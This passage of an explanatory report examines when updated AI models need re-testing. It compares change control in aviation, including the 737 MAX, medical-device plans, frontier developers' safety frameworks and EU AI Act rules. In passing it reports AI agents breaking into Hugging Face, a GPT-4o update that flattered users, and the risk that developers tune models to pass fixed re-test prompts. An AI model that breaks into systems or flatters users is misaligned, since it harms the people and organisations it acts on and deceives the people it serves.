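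When aircraft software changes, engineers carry out a change impact analysis, tracing the edit through the requirements, data flow, timing and memory use to find out what they must verify again. The FAA removed its detailed instructions for this analysis from Order 8110.49 in the late 2010s, and the best practices in its Advisory Circular 00-69 are shorter and less prescriptive. Engineers can trace the effects of a line of code only if someone has recorded which requirement it implements and which tests cover it.

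### Medical devices: approving the change in advance

The manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI may want to retrain its software several times a year, and a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time would be slow. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The guidance now in force, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), appeared in August 2025. The FDA (2024) had already named the three parts of a plan in the previous edition:

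- The Description of Modifications sets out the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The Modification Protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

In a 2024 draft covering all devices, the FDA also wanted the protocol to include pass criteria set in advance. For plans with several changes, it recommended a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to each change, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024).

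Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from two more makes of scanner if the new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the retrained version finds only 93%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A version that looks for tumours would be a different product. A plan to "improve accuracy" would probably be too vague. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that an FDA draft's points to consider included whether the proposed changes are specific enough.

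The FDA's final guidance has a flowchart and sets out when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The EU AI Act has a comparable provision for changes that a provider has planned in advance.

### Who decides that a change is minor?

| Type of change | Who first decides that it is minor | Who checks that decision |
|---|---|---|
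| Defense, Class II | The contractor | A local government representative, unless the government has delegated the check |
| Aviation, minor | Usually the manufacturer | The FAA accepts the method but may not see the data first |
| Aviation, not significant | The manufacturer makes the case | The FAA |
| Medical device, covered by a plan | The manufacturer proposes it in the plan | The FDA, before the change |
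| Medical device, outside any plan | The manufacturer | Possibly nobody until an inspection |

In every row, the company that wants the change makes the first judgement. This is sensible because it knows the product best, but it also pays for any extra testing and bears any delay. The FDA's plan is the only arrangement in which a regulator considers the particular change, and the test it must pass, before the company builds it. The manufacturer then runs the test and interprets the result.

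A check on a change's classification only works if the reviewer has an accurate description of the change, which the FAA did not have for the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a development of the existing 737, whose first version dated from 1967. The new model had larger engines and new flight software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, a rare manoeuvre. During certification, it extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the stabilizer further. According to widely reported figures, the limit for one activation rose from 0.6 degrees in the early design to 2.5 degrees in the final one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described the result as a shift from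 "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system".

Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments to reflect this change. The panel found that certification documents still described earlier versions of MCAS. It also found that nobody had adequately reviewed the design assumptions or worked out how the new version might add to the pilots' workload. One assumption was that pilots would immediately counter a strong, unexpected force on the controls by re-trimming the aircraft. Information about MCAS had also been cut from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand what the software did.

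The FAA's test pilots knew about MCAS's wider role in the summer of 2016, according to an inspector general's report quoted by The Columbian. But AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that key certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving pilot training told investigators they had not known. The FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that FAA certification engineers reviewed the system in detail only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

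According to the inspector general, the FAA relied on Boeing to identify which differences from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. But the inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, according to HSToday, and the panel likewise concluded that the rule for changed aircraft had been followed. So better compliance with the rules as written might not have been enough.

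MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The rules required Boeing to reassess each change and the areas it affected, but the sensor system was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not alter it. The rules therefore did not require anyone to reassess the sensor, even though a false reading could now make the software push the nose down. Both crashes appear to have involved this interaction. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine the areas that affect a change. Boeing's redesign prevented a single sensor from activating MCAS and prevented MCAS from activating repeatedly, according to AIN (2020).

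An updated safety assessment would have given the FAA's engineers an accurate account to challenge. It might not have prevented the crashes, because an engineer who trusted the assumption about pilots could have recorded the larger stabilizer movement and still judged it safe.

Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA certified the MAX, so it was not changing an approved product. The evidence was for an earlier version of the design, as with OpenAI's o1.

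### Which rules depend on foresight?

Aviation rules class a change as minor if it will have no appreciable effect. An engineer can often predict the effect of a new bracket from its weight and the strength of the metal, but nobody can reliably predict the effect of a round of fine-tuning, which may alter refusals the developer never meant to touch. If developers test only the changes they expect to have an appreciable effect, they won't test the ones they misjudge. Frontier developers' own triggers for retesting have the same weakness if they depend on a predicted gain in ability.

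The rule about areas affected by a change works only for products with separable parts and known connections between them. Some parts of an AI release fit this description. If a developer gives a model a new tool, engineers can list the permissions and prompts involved, much as they would trace a change in aircraft software. They can't trace a change to the weights this way, because one training step may adjust every number and no record links particular numbers to particular behaviours.

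Some rules require much less foresight from reviewers. Under the Space and Missile Systems Center's definition, a change is major if it touches an approved baseline, which reviewers can check for a model by comparing hashes. The drawback is that correcting a typing error in the system prompt also counts as a major change. The panel on the 737 MAX proposed that reviewers assume a change affects the whole aircraft until someone demonstrates otherwise. Demonstrating this for a typing error might take a sentence, while new weights would require running the evaluations again.

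The FDA's plan also suits AI fairly well, because the manufacturer doesn't have to predict how retraining will change the program. It has to set the pass criteria beforehand and then run the tests. But someone still has to know which tests to include. That is manageable for a program that finds bleeding in brain scans, since its errors are mostly missed bleeds and false alarms. It is much harder for a general chatbot. A predetermined plan would probably have let OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update through, unless the plan had included a limit on flattery.

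## When do frontier developers re-evaluate an updated model?

Defense, aviation and medical-device companies classify product changes under rules that a buyer or regulator wrote. AI developers mostly write their own rules, in safety frameworks they can revise whenever they like. These frameworks are much clearer about new models than about updates to existing ones.

### What the policies require

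Anthropic once had a numerical rule for when to re-evaluate a model. From October 2024, it promised a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of improvements made after the main training run had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods, so doubling both computing power and efficiency reaches the fourfold mark. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it lengthened the interval from three months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, and acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late.

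Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every model the company offers to the public. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic does not define "significantly", and the policy does not specify when the company must repeat a test.

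Anthropic can analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. The misalignment chapter of its August 2026 *Risk Report* is more than sixty pages long and concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". It covers all other models in about one page.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve a report only if comparisons with the risks of other companies' models play a major role in the decision. Outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic has heavily redacted a report on a "highly capable" model, or when the trust requests a review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar.

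Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report, or to track noteworthy departures and report them, generally in the next report. These departures resemble deviations in defense contracting, except that Anthropic approves them itself instead of needing a buyer's permission, and readers may learn of them months later.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of the company's High or Critical thresholds, unless an existing safeguards report deals with the risk. That includes a new frontier model, a significant change in how OpenAI offers an old one, and an incremental update that is unexpectedly capable. Other updates need no new assessment, but OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by testing for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes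 the tests as automated procedures supplemented by in-depth reviews, so a modest update might get only the automated tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process", which suggests that more checks will happen before a model is ready for release. An auditor would also have to read OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 with risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

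Google DeepMind has also moved from fixed intervals to judgement. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By 2025 it had replaced these intervals with regular evaluation of its most powerful models and of any model that seemed exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. It also sets an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level, so that a model that scores below the threshold should not reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. A longer gap between tests needs a wider margin, and the margin is only safe if models improve no faster than the company assumed.

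For major releases, practice roughly follows these texts. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied document substantial re-evaluation for major releases. But each developer decides what counts as major, and can release a variant of an existing model under a new name and at a higher price without assessing it separately.

### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and far more expensive version for difficult tasks. Its system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argued that OpenAI had released what was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks, including biological research, without any public safety tests. ("SOTA" stands for state of the art.)

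The benchmark scores they collected support part of this. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of very hard exam questions answered without tools, GPT-5.4 Pro came second to Gemini. But these scores compare it with rival products, and deciding whether it needed its own evaluation would require comparing it with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

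They found their more relevant evidence by accident. While testing another model, they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and noticed that Pro did considerably better. They did not report the size of the gap, and they could not check it against OpenAI's figures because GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

Commenters objected that Pro was probably an existing model, with OpenAI running the same weights several times in parallel and selecting the best answer. They argued that if the underlying model is safe to release, extra software around it should be safe too, because the original evaluation ought to allow for a malicious user who builds similar software. A customer can get part of the effect by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model pick the best reply. Mahajan and the co-author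 accepted much of this and corrected their post, adding that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. They still thought that a system with more computing power could be meaningfully more dangerous than the model alone.

The disagreement turns on how hard the evaluators pushed the original model. Suppose it completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

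1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If the selecting software always recognised a success, the Pro version would score 89%. An evaluation that allowed one attempt per task would badly understate this, while one that allowed ten and counted any success would already include it. OpenAI gave o1 twelve attempts at each hacking exercise, so those tests partly accounted for the effect of repeated attempts. But Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked best-of-N prompting, which takes the best of several answers.

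OpenAI has tested a Pro variant when it thought the extra computing power might matter. According to the GPT-5 system card, which Mahajan and the co-author quote, it ran the biological evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro because parallel computing can raise scores and the ordinary model was already near the High threshold. This rule is reasonable because a small gain matters most close to a threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it applied the rule to GPT-5.4 Pro. It may have tested the variant privately or decided that the existing margin was wide enough.

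Mahajan and a co-author considered a catastrophe from GPT-5.4 Pro highly unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's other protections, such as its classifiers. The omission was still a failure of record-keeping. The reasoning budget is a configuration item, so in a change record of perhaps a page, OpenAI would have stated that Pro's weights were the same, how many parallel attempts it used, and which test results were being carried over and why.

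### How small changes add up

A developer that tests every update can still let a model get gradually worse if it compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to 2% of harmful requests, and the developer accepts any update that raises this rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. Twelve updates that each raised the rate by 0.5 points would all pass, but together they would bring it to 8%, four times the original rate.

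The developer can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that had a full evaluation. The second update at the limit would then be 1.0 point above the baseline, and the developer would have to reject it or run a full evaluation. The developer should update the baseline only after such an evaluation, and the new rate must also stay below an absolute limit taken from the safety claim. Without the absolute limit, the model could still get half a point worse at every full evaluation.

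Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025, Anthropic measured the fourfold increase from the last model that had received a comprehensive assessment, so smaller increases added up. It now asks whether a model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, and a system card counts as a public analysis. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last and each with its own card, might therefore never require a separate analysis. The Risk Report limits the problem, because Anthropic has to reconsider all its public models at least every six months. Aviation regulators deal with the same loophole by judging each change together with the relevant earlier ones.

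Halving the margin from one percentage point to 0.5 also quadruples the requests needed per version, from about 3,100 to about 12,300 at a true failure rate of 2%. Automated tests only need more computing time, but human experts can't grade that many responses.

### Certifying that an update is no worse

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, offers a cheaper way to check a series of updates. The method, called DISCERN and published in September, works on decisions rather than free text. Suppose a developer replaces the classifier that decides whether to block a request. It runs the old and new versions on the same live traffic and notes where they disagree. Where they agree, the update can't have made anything worse, because both versions are right or both are wrong. The change in the error rate is therefore

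(share of requests where only the new version is wrong) − (share where only the old version is wrong),

and it can't exceed the share of requests on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 0.3% of requests and the developer tolerates a rise of one point, it can approve the update without asking anyone to judge a single decision. In practice, DISCERN uses a cautious upper estimate of the disagreement rate, since the developer sees only a sample of traffic.

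If the two versions disagree on 5% of requests, the error rate could have risen by up to five points, so people have to judge a random sample of the disagreements. The auditor gives more weight to requests that were less likely to be selected, then calculates an interval for the true change in error rate. The update passes once the top of the interval is below the tolerance, and an alarm goes off once the bottom is above zero. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable for a single look at the data, so a developer that looks every hour and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. DISCERN therefore uses a wider interval that stays reliable however often the developer looks.

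Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models, including 70 pairs of language models fine-tuned to classify text, and ran it more than once on each pair. At a tolerance of one point, 56% of the runs on acceptable updates passed with no human judgements. When the versions disagreed too often to pass this way, a run needed a median of 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 when people judged requests regardless of whether the versions agreed. In the main trials, DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of 660 runs on updates that had increased the error rate by at least two points, and in none of the 2,406 runs on updates that had not increased it. One harmful update was a form of compression called rank-halving, which an engineer might have expected to be as safe as storing the weights with fewer digits. It lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, while the lower-precision versions lost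 almost nothing.

If each check had a 5% chance of a false verdict, twelve independent checks would have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Balachandran instead sets an error budget for the whole series, for instance 5%, and gives each check a share that shrinks with the square of its position. The first check gets about 3.0 percentage points, the second 0.76 and the twelfth 0.02, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many updates follow. A smaller share requires stronger evidence, but by the paper's formula the twelfth check needs only a little over twice as many judgements as the first.

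The budget limits false verdicts, but a model can still deteriorate through correct ones. In Balachandran's scheme, each approved update becomes the standard for the next, so twelve correct approvals at a tolerance of half a point can still add up to a rise of six points. The developer could divide the half point among the twelve updates, but the number of judgements grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerance, so each check would need about 144 times as many. It is probably better to keep running the last fully evaluated version on a sample of traffic and compare every update with that. The two versions would disagree more often as time passed, so fewer updates would pass without further checks.

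DISCERN can also miss changes that affect only rare requests. If one request in 10,000 concerns nerve agents, a new classifier that no longer blocked any of them would differ from the old one on 0.01% of traffic and would pass at a tolerance of one percentage point. To catch this, the developer would have to run DISCERN on a collection of dangerous requests alone. The method allows this by giving separate verdicts for chosen categories of traffic.

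The method has a more basic limitation for chatbots, because two free-text answers are hardly ever identical. The versions would disagree on nearly every request, leaving almost no saving. Balachandran excludes open-ended answers that someone has to grade, and the largest language model in the trials had 1.4 billion weights, tiny by current standards. The proofs do not depend on model size, but nobody has yet reported a trial on a frontier developer's own updates. For now, the method would be best used on safeguards that make a yes-or-no decision.

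### A proposal with three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace phrases such as "material change" with triggers based on tests and records, each tied to a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks or in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
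| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move further than a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

If GPT-5.4 Pro is the same model with a larger computing budget, it would set off the component trigger, and OpenAI would have had to disclose the difference. A benchmark comparison with GPT-5.4 Thinking would determine whether it also needed a full evaluation. The edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 would also have required disclosure, whoever made it.

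The component trigger requires no prediction, since a developer can detect any component change by comparing hashes. The capability trigger is harder to apply because someone has to run the benchmarks after every change. New weights are not on the list of components, so retraining triggers a re-evaluation only if the benchmarks detect a difference. In effect, the proposal requires a short automated test after every update, and the result determines whether the developer must also run a long one.

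Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and describe them in words, such as a shift "beyond a defined threshold". They don't specify which behaviours matter, how large a shift is too large, or which version to measure it from. A developer could therefore compare each update only with the previous version and let small changes accumulate.

Abraham and Bucknall themselves point out that developers could game such a test. If a fixed set of prompts decides whether a developer must do more work, the developer has a reason to keep the model's answers to those prompts stable while its other behavior changes. This can happen unintentionally, since engineers naturally fix the failures they can see. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that neither would remove the problem. Secret tests seem stronger, though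 the tester has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where staff could read them.

### Re-testing and the pace of releases

Automated tests cost a large developer little to run. The accidental run of LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro, an unusually expensive model, cost $6,000 at customer prices. Ten such benchmarks on each of twelve updates would cost $720,000. Companies already spend much more on safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs.

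Time is the bigger constraint. According to miclchen, METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, but the UK's AI Security Institute had only three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Opus 4.6 came about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so four weeks of outside testing would have taken more than a third of that time. Testing for that long would be impossible between updates to a model that changes every two weeks.

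Delay also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Over a year, a month of expert testing before every minor update would add up to a far longer delay, while a day or two of automated tests would not.

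Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest how to weigh such costs. They separate failures that a company can price, such as a refund issued in error, from severe ones that it can't, and they set fixed limits on the severe ones regardless of any savings. On this view, a developer may reasonably accept a slightly worse coding assistant to avoid a week's delay, but not a model that helps more often with weapons. The automated tests that run on every update should therefore cover the severe risks first.

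The best argument against strict re-testing is that some updates are safety fixes. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer wants to retrain its classifiers within hours, and a long evaluation would leave users exposed. Anthropic planned for this in 2024 with a rapid-response process that retrains and tests classifiers against newly discovered attacks. But a test against the new attack does not show whether the classifier still blocks the old ones. The developer could release the patch under a written exception to the re-testing rule that expires after, say, two weeks unless it has compared the patched system with the last fully evaluated baseline by then.

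## When does an updated model count as a new model in EU law?

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether an update needs new tests, but some updates also have legal consequences under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and for AI systems, the products that companies build with models. Some systems count as high-risk because of what people use them for. A recruitment tool that runs on a chatbot developer's model can fall under both sets of rules, which have different criteria for when a change creates a new model or system.

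### High-risk systems: substantial modification

High-risk systems include safety components of products such as medical devices, and software for certain sensitive decisions about people. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Before launch, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

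Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a system with a substantial modification.

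The most detailed recent analysis of these provisions is *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which Daniel Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. CERRE members including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com gave support or input to the series it belongs to. These companies have an interest in a narrow definition, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content.

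A new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. The Act's concept comes from older EU product law, and the Commission's handbook on that law, the Blue Guide, lets a company skip tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. In American defense practice, an approved design change similarly requires only the verification specified in the change proposal.

Under Article 25, another company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, for example by supplying information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

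The first conformity assessment works much like a baseline. Every later change is compared with it, so a provider can't excuse the tenth small update because it differs little from the ninth. But the provider also largely decides how much the assessment covers. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice, because a provider that defines a broad scope will have fewer changes to reassess later. A broad scope should require more evidence, and the baseline is reliable only if that evidence is checked well.

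### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after launch do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the first conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The American FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices follow the same idea.

Suppose a vendor's recruitment tool shortlists 20% of male applicants and 19% of equally qualified female applicants. The vendor plans to retrain it every year and commits to keeping the gap below two percentage points. If the retrained tool shortlists 20% and 18.5%, the change stays within the plan. If it shortlists 20% and 16%, the gap is outside the range the vendor assessed, and the exception no longer applies. If the plan said only that the vendor would "retrain regularly", it would be very hard to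 tell which of these results it covered.

A change to one AI system can also affect how another behaves, even if the law does not treat either as modified. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk before an operation. A second system monitors patients on the ward afterwards, with looser alarm thresholds for those the first system rated low-risk. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. If some of them now receive a lower rating, the ward system will monitor them less closely, using thresholds that its own vendor validated on the old ratings. The combination has changed, although the individual systems may not have been substantially modified. The aviation rules left a similar gap for the 737 MAX, whose sensor had not changed.

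### Testing the definition on a recruitment tool

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. CERRE then changes one element of the example at a time and leaves open whether each version would be a substantial modification.

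| Change | Who makes it | What the answer seems to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks outside applicants for every job, not only entry-level ones | Retailer | How narrowly the vendor defined the assessed purpose |
| The model is retrained on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether the vendor planned for this and set limits |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, through the vendor's own settings page | Whether the vendor assessed that range of settings |
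| A newer GPAI model inside the tool | Vendor | Whether the assessment allowed for a swap, and how far accuracy moves |

Extending the recruitment tool to every job is probably a substantial modification if the assessment covered only entry-level roles. Article 3(23) refers to the purpose for which the system "has been assessed", and a competency profile for shelf-stackers is poor evidence that the tool can rank accountants. CERRE treats the case as ambiguous because the tool would still be used for recruitment, one of the Act's listed categories.

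The new scoring weights show why the list of configuration items should include settings. The retailer hasn't changed the code or the training data, so a hash of the software would be the same, yet different people now get interviews. If the vendor tested the full range of settings, the retailer is using the product as assessed. If the vendor tested only the default, the retailer may have become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the weights, probably without knowing it.

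Swapping the underlying model is the hardest case. In CERRE's example, the swap significantly affects accuracy, which is one of the Act's requirements. A model that is more accurate on average can still be less accurate for one group, so the vendor would need to measure both overall accuracy and accuracy for each group before concluding that compliance is unaffected.

General-purpose systems often have no first assessment to compare with. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a chatbot clearly changes its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The position is less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and HR staff start using it to summarise and compare CVs. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly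 applicable and does not exclude them. Providers therefore have a strong reason to exclude those uses in their terms, whether or not customers comply.

Developers often test an update by randomly routing some users to it and comparing the results, as OpenAI did before releasing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has a separate regulated procedure for high-risk systems. According to CERRE, a provider that tests an update inside a live high-risk system could be doing research or could already have deployed the modified system. If it has deployed the system, any new assessment the update required should have come before the test.

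### The dates, and the missing guidance

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

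Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches its recruitment tool in November 2027 may therefore stay outside the high-risk rules until it redesigns the tool, which gives it a reason to keep an old design even when a better one exists. The test of a significant change in design is also worded differently from "substantial modification", so a company can't safely assume that the two thresholds are identical.

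The Commission's AI Office has promised guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and Mayer Brown's review of new guidance at the end of July covered high-risk classification and transparency but did not mention substantial modification. CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not qualify, organised by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or human oversight. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Both would help. CERRE also urges the AI Office to generally keep routine updates outside the regime, but it is hard to say in advance which updates are routine for a model whose behaviour can change after a short round of fine-tuning.

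### GPAI models: one model from the first training run

The rules for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The main text on when a model counts as new is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

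Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins when the provider starts its large pre-training run, which builds general abilities from a large amount of data. Any later changes to the model by the provider, or by a contractor on its behalf, count as development of the same model, whether they happen before or after launch. The Commission adopted this broad reading because developers repeatedly fine-tune, compress and merge models, which makes it difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins.

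This means the o1 checkpoint OpenAI tested for catastrophic risks and the o1 it released were probably the same model under EU law. The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking and the version people downloaded were probably also the same model, as long as both came from one pre-training run. A developer could sell several generations of a product, with different names and very different abilities, that all count as one model. Outsiders usually can't tell when this is the case, because developers rarely say which products share a pre-training run.

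Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and according to the guidelines that deadline applies throughout a model's lifecycle. On that reading, the rule lets a model launched in June 2025 keep the 2027 deadline however much its developer retrains it in 2026, while a rival's new model with the same abilities must comply at once.

A court might not accept all of this interpretation. Recital 97 of the Act, which the Commission itself quotes, provides that GPAI models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". That wording is not limited to modifications by other companies, but the Commission applies it only to those.

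### The one-third test for other companies

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

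Because "significant" is vague, the Commission added an indicative test. A modifier counts as a provider if modifying the model takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Who modifies the model | FLOP used | Line that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | Not a provider |
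| Another company | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | Provider of the modified model |
| Another company that can't find out or estimate the original figure | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Provider of the modified model |
| The original provider | Either amount | None | Same model |

The third case in the table is a fallback for modifiers that cannot reasonably know or estimate the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other GPAI models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², because 10²³ is the Commission's indicative threshold for counting as a GPAI model. Two companies could therefore make the same change to the same model, and only the one that lacked the original figure would become a provider. Original developers can prevent this by publishing their training compute.

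The threshold is approximate because it is calculated from an estimate. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, the error is no more than 30% of the estimated figure. If the estimate of 6 × 10²⁵ could be off by 30% either way, the threshold could lie anywhere from 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁵. The modifier that used 1 × 10²⁵ would be below it even if the true amount were 30% above its own estimate. The modifier that used 2.1 × 10²⁵ might be on either side.

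When counting compute for a model with systemic risk, a company must include the compute it used to generate private synthetic training data, including data it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. It can leave out compute used for evaluations, red teaming and failed experiments, and for training a "parent" model whose abilities it then transferred to a smaller one (distillation).

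If a company's modification makes it the provider of a new model, its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modified one is presumed to have it too. The new provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risks itself.

It can be unclear who has modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that a customer who fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers might not count as the modifier, however much compute the fine-tuning uses.

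### Is compute the right measure?

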